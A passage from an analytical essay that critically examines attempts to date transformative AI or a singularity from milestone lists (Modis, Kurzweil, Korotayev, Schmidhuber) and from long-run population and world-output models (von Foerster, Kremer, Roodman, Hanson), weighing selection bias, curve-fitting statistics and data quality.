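logistic: change = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) × (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))],

where M = 0.1375, α = 0.7735 and the midpoint n₀ is 27.89, almost exactly at the Internet. Turned back into gaps, in years, the two curves compare like this:

| Milestone | Actual gap to the next | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25: Industrial Revolution | 123 | 130 | 108 |
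| 26: modern physics, electricity, car | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| 27: DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| 28: Internet, human genome | not known in 2002 | 13 | 38 |
| 29 | | 6 | 45 |
| 30 | | 3 | 69 |

Modis's exponential curve, counted from the last milestone in 1995, puts the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while his logistic curve puts them in 2033 and 2078. The 2002 paper counted from 2000, so it gave 2038 and 2083 for the logistic curve. The gaps between milestones on the exponential curve shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only about 25 years. In the 2012 version, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. Modis warned that the uncertainty in that date could easily exceed twenty years.

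The two curves describe the past almost equally well until the gap between 1950 and 1995. Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic curve and 30% for the exponential. Each figure comes from a separate test of one curve, and is the chance that random errors alone would produce a fit at least as poor if that curve were correct. The figures are therefore not odds of 70 to 30, and a result of 30% is no reason to reject the exponential. The tests also left out some sources of error, including any error in the assumption of equal importance.

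So the preference for the logistic curve rests largely on a single gap, and both ends of it come from Modis's own list. On Kurzweil's chart, which includes the personal computer, the last gap is 14 years instead of 45. Modis himself called the quality of the fit a weak argument. He also relied on the common-sense view that infinite change within a human lifetime is absurd, and on the idea that a system with too many connections becomes less able to adapt. But the logistic curve's symmetry also led him to the strange conclusion that the universe is about halfway through its life and has roughly another 15 billion years left.

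### What happened to the forecasts

In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022), he noted that none of the five milestones due by 2021 on the exponential curve had appeared. He kept the logistic dates of 2033 and 2078. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, and that 2078 might bring teleportation or the creation of life. He also mentioned two undated future milestones from Boyer's list, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear. The method gives a year for a milestone, but the forecaster has to imagine what the milestone will be.

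It also has no resolution criteria, so Modis himself decided that nothing since 1995 qualified. He rejected a suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list. But the failure of the exponential does not depend much on his strictness. The exponential required five events on the scale of nuclear energy or the Internet within thirteen years, and then one every few days, and no reasonable way of counting gives that.

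The logistic forecast also changed. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) uses a new list, which covers only human history since the domestication of fire. Its 128 entries come from Sagan, Boyer, a list Modis had compiled with a neuroscientist, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he edited, with a few additions from other scientists. He had emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions. The entries form 14 clusters, the latest of which is AI, dated 2023.

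That makes the gap after the Internet 28 years. AI arrived ten years before the logistic curve's date for the next milestone and about fifteen years after the exponential curve's. Modis fitted a new logistic curve, which puts the next milestone in 2052 if he uses all the entries and in 2050 if he uses only events that appear at least twice. He expects it to bring less change than AI, and suggests it could involve advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The 2026 paper repeats a date of around 2050.

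Modis thinks the arrival of AI supports his view that change is at its peak. But his estimate of the peak has moved nearly a whole milestone later, from the Internet in his 2002 fit to just before AI in the new one. Both fits place the peak at about the newest event on the list, and neither has any data for the decline it predicts.

The range from 2050 to 2052 reflects two versions of one fit and is not a margin of error. Other defensible choices move the date much further. Modis says that the forecast depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. Those milestones have only five gaps between them, and the curve has three adjustable numbers. The older entries have little effect on the result, even though the domestication of fire moved from 325,000 years ago in one list to 700,000 in the other. Since the Renaissance, the gaps have shortened from 311 years to 28, by an average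 factor of about 1.8 per milestone. If they kept shortening at that rate, the next gap would be about 15 years and the next milestone would come in about 2038.

The assumption of equal importance affects the date at least as much. The same curve puts the next milestone in about 2080 if AI turns out to be twice as important as the average milestone, and in about 2037 if it is half as important. Modis defines a milestone's importance partly by the length of the gap before the next one, so nobody can know how important AI is until the next milestone arrives. He therefore has to assume AI's importance to predict the gap.

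The new list cannot date transformative AI either, because AI is already on it. Modis assumed that the turning points on the list were equally important, and did not measure what AI had done to the economy or society. Taken literally, his assumption would mean that the AI of 2023 ranks with the Industrial Revolution and that transformative AI has already arrived.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

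Kurzweil himself has long expected that a machine will pass a valid Turing test, and so reach human-level intelligence, by 2029, and that the singularity will come in 2045. Neither date comes from a list of milestones.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then match the whole of humanity:

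(10¹² / 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶.

Kurzweil projected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so a year's production of computing would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. He dated the singularity to that time. The date therefore combines a trend in the price of computing with a judgement about how much computing is enough. AI Impacts sees no clear reason to require a billion times humanity's computing power, since matching it could be profoundly disruptive. Under Kurzweil's projection, computing would reach that lower threshold in the early 2030s.

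The 2029 date also depends on advances in software. Kurzweil expected personal computers to have enough power to imitate a brain by about 2020, and researchers to have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He based the second forecast on brain scanning, whose resolution he said was doubling every year. AI Impacts notes that he argued software would advance quickly but did not show, in terms of years, that it would keep pace with hardware.

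Modis objected that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. He looked at American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, and estimated that by the time such growth seriously affects society, at most a fourteenfold increase remains. In a reply published alongside Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil agreed that any one technology levels off but argued that another then takes over. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to follow. He argued that computations per second per dollar had therefore grown exponentially for more than a century, and calculated that the laws of physics still allowed a trillions-fold improvement. He added that better algorithms had made computers about 43,000 times faster at one planning problem between 1988 and 2003,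 on top of a thousandfold gain from hardware.

Modis responded to the point about successive technologies by arguing that their small S-curves form a larger one, which also levels off. He may be right, but we can't tell from this when the larger curve will level off. Early in an S-curve, the data look exponential whether the ceiling is ten times higher or a trillion times higher, so the disagreement is about physics and engineering. Oil and population are poor guides to resolving it. Kurzweil's physical limit shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that engineers will use that room at the same pace.

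Kurzweil's one claim about the pace of turning points themselves was that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or major technical innovations, was doubling every decade. Modis's list allows a rough test. If growth at that rate produced one milestone between 1950 and 1995, it should have produced about five more by 2021, as many as Modis's exponential required. Modis counted no new milestones by then. Kurzweil could answer that a paradigm shift is a smaller event than a canonical milestone, but testing that version of his claim would require a list of smaller events and a rule for choosing them.

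## Is the acceleration in history or in the way the lists were made?

Modis's milestones get closer together towards the present. History may have sped up, or the people who list important events may divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. Extending the shrinking gaps into the future makes sense only if history itself has sped up.

### Two lists and one curve

The best evidence that the pattern is real is that two people found it separately. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared Modis's list with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years until the next event, and then fitted the equation

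rate = C / (t* − t),

where t is the date of the event, C is a constant and t* is the endpoint, the date at which the rate would become infinite. With C = 2, the curve gives one major event per century when the endpoint is 200 years away, and one per thousand years when it is 2,000 years away.

Korotayev also let the power of (t* − t) vary, so the data could have favoured a different shape. In both cases the best power was almost exactly 1:

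| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 27 | 20 |
| First and last entry | Milky Way; Internet and human genome | origin of life; collapse of the Communist bloc |
| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Power of (t* − t) | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Endpoint t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so these fits are nearly perfect. (The list has 27 entries instead of Modis's 28 because Korotayev used Kurzweil's version, which leaves out the Big Bang.)

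Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew about the other's list. They had no sources in common. Modis used works published in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works or Russian translations. Panov's later English article cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev worked from the earlier Russian version.

The lists also differ. Only the origin of life, four billion years ago, has much the same name and date on both. Both have an entry for 1950, but Modis's is about DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and Panov's is about the shift of workers into services and information. The two lists have little in common between the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, and the arrival of modern humans. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, while Panov mostly follows the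 boundaries of geological periods and then changes in stone tools.

Korotayev was sceptical at first. He had many complaints about how both men had chosen, described and dated their events, and took the lists seriously only after he saw that the same equation closely fit both. He concluded that the pace of change on Earth had followed a simple law for about four billion years.

### How a compiler could produce the same curve

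Suppose history has no such law, and someone writing in 2000 picks events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years earlier, so that each is half as old as the one before. The gap after the 800-year-old event is 400 years, or half its age, so the rate is 1/400, or 2/800. All along the list, the rate is 2 divided by the event's age.

More generally, if each event is a fraction r as old as the one before, an event of age A is followed by a gap of A × (1 − r). The rate is then

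rate = 1 / [A × (1 − r)] = C / A, with C = 1 / (1 − r).

This is Korotayev's equation, with the compiler's own date as the endpoint, as in The Technium's objection to Kurzweil's chart.

A value of C near 2 means that r is about one half, which reflects how many entries the compiler included. Keeping only every second entry of a list with r = 0.5 would give r = 0.25 and C = 1.33, although the history would be the same. With the power fixed at 1, C is about 2.0 for Modis's list and 1.7 for Panov's. Panov's C is lower because his list has fewer entries over a similar span. The two constants are similar mostly because both men wrote lists of twenty to thirty entries.

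The close endpoints also have a simple explanation. Both men were writing shortly after 2000, and both lists have an entry for 1950 followed by one in the 1990s. The endpoint depends heavily on the last gap, which is 45 years in one list and 41 in the other. Korotayev thinks the match is largely a coincidence and warns against making too much of it.

Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, suggests that compilers space events this way because people and history books give the same amount of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago, for example, gets about as much space as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago. Each stretch then supplies roughly the same number of "important" events, so their ages fall by a constant factor from one stretch to the next.

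Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, made such a list himself. It starts with modern humans leaving Africa about 41,000 years before 2040 and halves the remaining time at each step, passing through agriculture, writing and the industrial revolution. He allowed each date an error of about 10%, and many entries combine several developments, such as one that covers the Mongol empire, guns, European printing and the Reformation. With that much freedom, a compiler can find something important near almost any date. Schmidhuber told readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to live to see its endpoint in 2040.

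He also imagined a historian in 1525. Printing reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on about 1540.

Using separate sources doesn't remove a habit that all compilers share. Modis and Panov read different books, but both looked back from about 2000, as did nearly all the authors they read. Older evidence is also scarcer. Archaeologists can distinguish two inventions made fifty years apart in the nineteenth century, but usually not in the Old Stone Age.

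People plainly invent more in a century now than they did in a thousand years of the Old Stone Age, and we know this without a list of milestones. But the same curve would appear whether the even spacing between milestones came from history or from the way the lists were compiled, so the fit can't show which.

### Why an R² of 0.999 is weak evidence

The gaps on Modis's list range from six billion years to 45 years. R² compares the curve's errors with that range on a logarithmic scale, so even large errors hardly affect it. For example, the gap after the first stone tools is 1.6 million years on the list but about 1.1 million on Korotayev's curve. A typical gap differs from the curve by about 20%. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) similarly said of Kurzweil's chart that it is fairly easy to get something like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

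R² is even less useful for estimating the endpoint. Moving t* by fifty years barely changes the age of an event a million years ago, so only the last few entries can help locate t*. On Modis's list, an endpoint of 2000 gives an R² of 0.9986 and an endpoint of 2100 gives 0.998, a difference too small to justify choosing one date over the other.

Modis had criticised Kurzweil for relying on this kind of statistic. He preferred chi-squared, which compares a curve's errors with the uncertainty in the data. For the output of the American economy, an exponential and a logistic curve both had good correlations, but the logistic curve was three times better by chi-squared. A similar test of Korotayev's curve would need a realistic error for each milestone that covers the choice of events as well as their dates, and nobody knows how large that error is.

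### Changing a few recent entries

Small changes to the list show how much the endpoint depends on the compiler's choices. The calculations below use Korotayev's equation with the power fixed at 1, and the endpoint is the date that minimizes the squared errors in the logarithms of the gaps. For the unchanged list, this gives 2027, two years earlier than in Korotayev's own fit.

| Change to Modis's list | Endpoint |
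|---|---|
| No change | 2027 |
| Merge the entries for 1900 and 1950 into one, dated 1925 | 2065 |
| Split off the personal computer as an entry in 1981 | 2008 |
| Add generative AI in 2023 | 2043 |
| Leave out the Internet and human genome | 2003 |

A historian could defend any of these changes. Sagan's calendar has a similar merged entry, Kurzweil's main chart lists the personal computer separately, and Modis later added AI. Yet the endpoint ranges from 2003 to 2065 across the versions of the list, and R² rounds to 0.999 for every one.

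Adding generative AI moves the endpoint 16 years later. Korotayev's curve puts the next milestone after 1995 in about 2012, so an event in 2023 makes the last gap longer than expected, and the fitted rate takes longer to become infinite.

The calculated endpoint also depends on the method. Panov estimated that each period in his list was shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.67, and calculated an endpoint of 2004. Korotayev got 2027 from the same list. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, got 1981 using his own series and a different method.

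Errors in the older entries have almost no effect on the fit. Modis's original 2002 paper dated the invention of agriculture to 11,000 years ago, but his 2003 magazine article and the table in his 2012 chapter put it at 19,200, which Korotayev treats as a misprint. The 2012 table also dates techniques for starting fire to 11,000 years ago, after agriculture. Swapping the two labels wouldn't change the fit because the equation uses only the dates, so a list with the wrong event attached to every date could still have an R² of 0.999.

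### Does recent history only look more eventful?

Critics were worried about how the milestones were selected before Kurzweil's book appeared. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether such trends could predict anything, or whether people were just drawing a line through milestones they had picked arbitrarily.

Modis himself asked whether there might be no acceleration at all, in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter titled "Playing the Devil's Advocate". He thought the exponential pattern could arise simply because people know more about recent events and society remembers fewer old ones. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was, or even the Internet. He later wrote that the book's editor had objected vehemently to the passage.

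By 2025 Modis had answered that if a compiler picks only a handful of the most important events in 700,000 years, their importance should survive the passage of time. The milestones since the Renaissance, which largely determine his forecast, are also recent enough that historians are unlikely to have forgotten anything comparable. He added that people had recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once, so the list was unlikely to be missing a recent milestone.

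This reasonably answers the worry about forgotten events, but it doesn't deal with how compilers group the events they remember. Modis's milestone for around 1900 combines 19 entries, including electricity, the telephone, the car, the aeroplane and the First World War. A compiler working in 1930 might well have counted several of those as separate turning points. In 2025 the Internet and AI each have their own milestone, and a later compiler might combine them as the arrival of computing. Schmidhuber's imaginary historian of 1525 needed only about 75 years of well-remembered events to find an acceleration, so using a short period doesn't prevent this problem.

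Instant recognition is also a doubtful test of importance. It shows that contemporaries were impressed, but later historians might revise that judgement.

### How to tell the explanations apart

One test would be to fix the selection rule before looking at the dates. A researcher could, for example, include every technology that at least a tenth of humanity came to use, and have people who don't know about the curve apply the rule. The rule would also need a criterion for when two inventions count as one. If the gaps still shrank by a steady factor, the compiler's memory would be a less likely explanation. Uneven records would remain a problem, because many early inventions have left no trace.

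Another test would compare lists compiled in different centuries. If the acceleration follows a law with a fixed endpoint, lists from 1700, 1800 and 1900 should all point to roughly the same date. If it comes from the compilers' habits, later lists should point to later dates.

Cutting recent entries off a modern list can't replace this test, which needs a list actually written at the earlier date. If Modis's list stops at 1900, the equation still gives an endpoint of about 2030. This isn't a successful prediction from old data, because Modis chose the older entries around 2000 and their spacing still reflects his viewpoint.

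According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams tried in 1909 to calculate when the acceleration of human history would reach its limit. One version gave 1921, twelve years ahead, and the other gave 2025, very close to the modern endpoints. The case is weak evidence either way because Adams used a different method, and his two dates support opposite conclusions.

Later events also provide a test of the equation, but a weak one without a rule for selecting milestones. Taken literally, Korotayev's fit to Modis's list puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. Modis has accepted only one milestone since 1995, so by his standard the prediction has failed. A more generous compiler could choose the breakthrough in image recognition by neural networks for 2012 and the first widely used mRNA vaccines for 2020, and call the prediction a success.

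Korotayev does not expect the equation to hold all the way to its endpoint. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029, and reads the date as a sign that the long acceleration is giving way to a slowdown. He mainly compares it to world population, which followed a curve of the same form until the early 1970s and then fell below it, decades before that curve's endpoint. He thinks the pace of change on Earth has also begun to slow.

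If Korotayev is right that a slowdown follows the acceleration, even a precise endpoint would not date the arrival of transformative AI. But the milestones provide little evidence for the slowdown either. The curve that fits them rises all the way to the endpoint, and his case for a slowdown is based mainly on figures for population, economic output and the pace of research.

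## Does the record of population and economic growth do better?

A list of milestones depends on somebody's view of what mattered. World population and output should not have this problem, because researchers can estimate them for any year, whether or not anything memorable happened. Forecasters have fitted curves to long records of both, and several of these curves also reach infinity within a human lifetime.

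### The population curve that ended in November 2026

The best-known of these curves appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three authors argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with nature and grow faster. Their equation was

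population = 179 billion / (years left until the endpoint)^0.99,

with an endpoint in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Because the power is so close to 1, population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. A doubling that begins 200 years before the endpoint takes about 100 years, and the next takes about 50. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so the total never becomes infinite.

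The equation's typical error was only 7%. Von Foerster and his co-authors used it to name Friday 13 November 2026 as the day population would become infinite. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to attract attention. The date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

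The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). But total population took much longer to fall below the equation's forecast. Umpleby's list of follow-ups to the paper that proposed the equation includes a 1987 item from *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The equation gives 4.7 billion people for that year, when there were about 5 billion. Population dropped below the curve only in the mid-1990s, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was on track for 25 years after growth had begun to slow. For 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion, more than three times the true figure.

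The good fit also made the endpoint look more certain than it was. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the equation, an endpoint of about 2100 fits reasonably well if the power is 1.17 instead of 0.99. Taagepera (2013), in *A world population growth model*, reports that a similar curve fits the 1,500 years up to 1900 and reaches infinity in about 2000.

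### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave this kind of curve an economic explanation and extended the population record to a million years. He starts from the fact that people can share an idea without using it up. If one farmer copies another's better plough, both farmers have one. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Before the industrial era, better technology mostly led to more surviving children instead of higher incomes, and those children had ideas in turn.

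A simple version shows why this produces a hyperbola. Let P be population and A the level of technology, and suppose that, with a fixed amount of land,

output = A × P^(2/3).

Output per person is then A / P^(1/3). If it always returns to subsistence level, population's growth rate must be three times technology's. If technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people, population's growth rate is too, which gives von Foerster's curve with a power of 1. A more cautious assumption is that existing technology does not help people find new ideas. Population's growth rate is then proportional to P^(2/3), so population grows more slowly but still reaches infinity in finite time.

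Modern economies also reinvest output in machines, education and research. Roodman gives an example that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and one unit of output. If all four inputs double in a generation, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and each produces twice as much. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. Because the inputs have tripled, output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich society becomes.

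Kremer's loop ended when higher incomes no longer led people to have more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats the slowdown in population growth as the moment the singularity was cancelled. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the theory can explain both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years. New ideas get harder to find, so an economy needs ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Once population stopped responding to output, there was no reason to expect acceleration.

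If this is right, the old curve describes a process that has stopped. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* found little puzzling about this, since models of early growth naturally fail at some point. The reader also noted that Kremer had adjusted his own model to allow for that.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, used output instead of population because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form,

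growth rate = s × output^B + δ + random shock.

Here, s sets the strength of reinvestment and δ allows for decay. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the average growth rate is constant, and if B is above zero, output can reach infinity in finite time. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by nearly half.

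The shocks occur at every moment and affect all later growth, so the effect of early good luck can grow over time. Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC many times. In one simulated history he plotted, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. The median year of explosion was 1527. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, and the chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives an even chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043.

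Roodman puts a 95% range of 16 years on either side of 2047. This range shows how precisely the data determine the median if the model is correct, and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. The date also depends on which data go into it:

| Data used | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, roughly one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 and later ones by less | 2043 |
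| The same, with the oldest figures divided by 2.7 and later ones by less | 2050 |
| Output since 1 million BC, roughly one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Large errors in the ancient figures hardly matter if they all lie in the same direction, but the choice between population and output moves the forecast date by 128 years. The model fits output per person so badly that the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BC.

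Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, several high or low results in a row should be rare. Roodman concluded that the model could not fully account for the industrial revolution or for the slower, steadier growth of recent decades.

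The model has only one way to treat the slow growth since the 1960s, which is as a long run of bad luck. A short calculation shows how much this affects the date. Without the shocks and the small decay term, the growth rate on a curve like this is

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left until the endpoint).

With B at 0.55 and 28 years left until 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5% a year. Output had doubled since 2000, which is an average of about 3.7% a year. For 2026 the curve gives 8.7%, nearly three times the recent rate of about 3%. If we put 3% into the formula instead, the endpoint is 61 years away, in the 2080s. A median of 2047 therefore depends on growth soon returning to the curve, which it departed from decades ago.

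The forecast has also moved later as new data came in. With the same series cut off in 2000, Roodman's median was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, so the median date was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. Roodman's full paper, posted as a preprint in May 2026, keeps the estimates from June 2020. Slow growth since 2020 makes an early date less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model allows for sudden acceleration.

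Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, output shot up and then collapsed. He reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another boom. But the curve doesn't distinguish a boom caused by AI from one caused by something else.

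### Growth in a few large steps

The economist Robin Hanson modelled the same history as a series of periods, or "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output since 2 million BC. A hyperbola fitted these data with an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Two models built from modes did much better:

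| | Three modes | Four modes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in the hunting era | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Doubling time in the farming era | 909 years | 860 years |
| Doubling time in an intermediate mode from 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Doubling time in the industrial era | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Average error | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The models have the same number of adjustable parameters, because the three-mode version uses extra ones to set how sharp or gradual the transitions are. That version treats the industrial revolution as one slow transition that reached its midpoint in 2020.

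To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up by the same factor as in an earlier transition. In the three-mode model, the step from farming to industry cut the doubling time from 909 years to 6.3 years, a factor of 144. Another step of that size would cut it to 2.3 weeks. The step from hunting to farming was larger, and repeating it would cut the current doubling time to 1.3 weeks.

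With four modes, the latest step cuts the doubling time from 58 years to 15, a factor of about four, and repeating it would give a doubling time of 4 years. Repeating one of the earlier steps would give anything from about three weeks to a year. As with the milestone lists, the forecast depends on the compiler's choices. Whether the world economy will double every few weeks or every few years depends on whether the industrial revolution counts as one turning point or two, and both versions fit the data almost equally well.

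The dates vary even more. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would multiply output by as much as an earlier mode had. The four-mode model then puts the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode is used. The three-mode model gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. Counting only the growth that occurs while a mode is dominant gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tried treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, although brain size is not economic output, and got dates from 2072 to 2162.

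Hanson then checked what the models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

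Hanson's forecast of the growth rate changed too. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an early announcement of the work, forecast a doubling time between one month and four years. In the 2000 revision he preferred a few weeks, and the abstract of his later version says "days, not years". Recent growth gives little support to the three-mode model. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, and the world economy has not moved towards that rate.

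### How much can the ancient figures support?

Researchers have no output statistics for most of this history. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many dates before 1500, he filled in income per person by assuming that it rose with population. His figures for ancient output are therefore largely derived from population estimates.

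A few early population estimates can determine a whole growth mode. Hanson's data begin with about ten thousand people in 2 million BC. The population then doubles 8.6 times to reach four million in 10,000 BC, or once every 230,000 years, and this is the growth rate of his hunting mode. But the first number comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and Roodman points out that many more people may have been alive. Hanson's next figure, half a million people, seems to result from an arithmetical error. Roodman multiplied the population density and land area given in its source and got 9.65 million.

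Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support in this evidence for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also fitted a growth equation to population data up to 1700 to see whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. His estimate for the equivalent of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with both steady exponential growth and a curve almost as steep as Roodman's.

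Garfinkel leans towards the view that the pattern of growth changed once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution. If population size were the main cause, it would be odd that the breakthrough came in Britain when China had about thirty times as many people. South Korea has at times grown roughly ten times as fast as North Korea, which shows how much institutions can hold growth back. Farming societies were also limited by getting nearly all their energy from plants and animals, until coal removed that limit.

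In his replies to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that bad data weaken the case for both views, and that continuous acceleration is the simpler view. A model with three separate growth rates has more parameters to adjust, yet in his view it still fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly.

He also gave a rough argument that growth had sped up before 1700. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it about 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes. But this depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If that estimate is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible, and most of the evidence for earlier acceleration disappears.

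Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to size (B = 1), although any B above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, but did not think this implied a calmer future, since Hanson's model of episodes also predicts a huge acceleration.

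Garfinkel conceded that two past jumps in the growth rate would make at least one more jump more likely than not, but his estimate did not include a date. Christiano read the growth record as "maybe, maybe not", which he considered enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He did not trust the dates from Roodman's model, because a period of stagnation makes further stagnation more likely and the model does not account for this. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

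### Could AI restart the loop?

Kremer's loop needs output to produce more inventors. Higher incomes no longer lead parents to have more children, but companies can spend revenue on computers. If AI can do researchers' work, those computers could run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. Alexander and Davidson both think rapid acceleration could return this way. The same models that explain steady growth since the late nineteenth century would then predict faster growth.

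This makes the long record somewhat relevant to AI, but it also changes how we can interpret a date like 2047. Roodman's curve assumes that the loop has been running all along. If the loop stopped in the 1960s and needs AI to restart it, the timing of the next acceleration depends on when machines can replace researchers and how quickly firms can build and use those machines, neither of which can be estimated from ancient population data.

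In his replies, Christiano gives an example of how a restart would appear in economic statistics. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of total output, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. World growth of about 3% a year rules out an automated sector of that size and speed today, but a much smaller one could double several times before it showed up in the figures.

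## Can past cases tell us the odds of an event that has never happened?

Forecasters can ask how long comparable inventions took to develop, instead of extending growth records. Insurers similarly use a reference class of past cases when they price cover for a new driver based on how often drivers of the same age have crashed.

But any event belongs to many classes. The new driver may also own a fast car and live in a quiet village, and each of those groups has its own accident rate. Insurers have enough records to find drivers who fit all three descriptions, but nobody has such records for AGI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives an example in which the choice of class changes the odds by a factor of ten thousand. He asks how likely any given century is to be the most important in history. If humanity's past and future together cover 1,000 centuries, the starting odds are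 1 in 1,000. If civilisation may last for billions of years, the odds fall below 1 in 10 million.

### Counting failures

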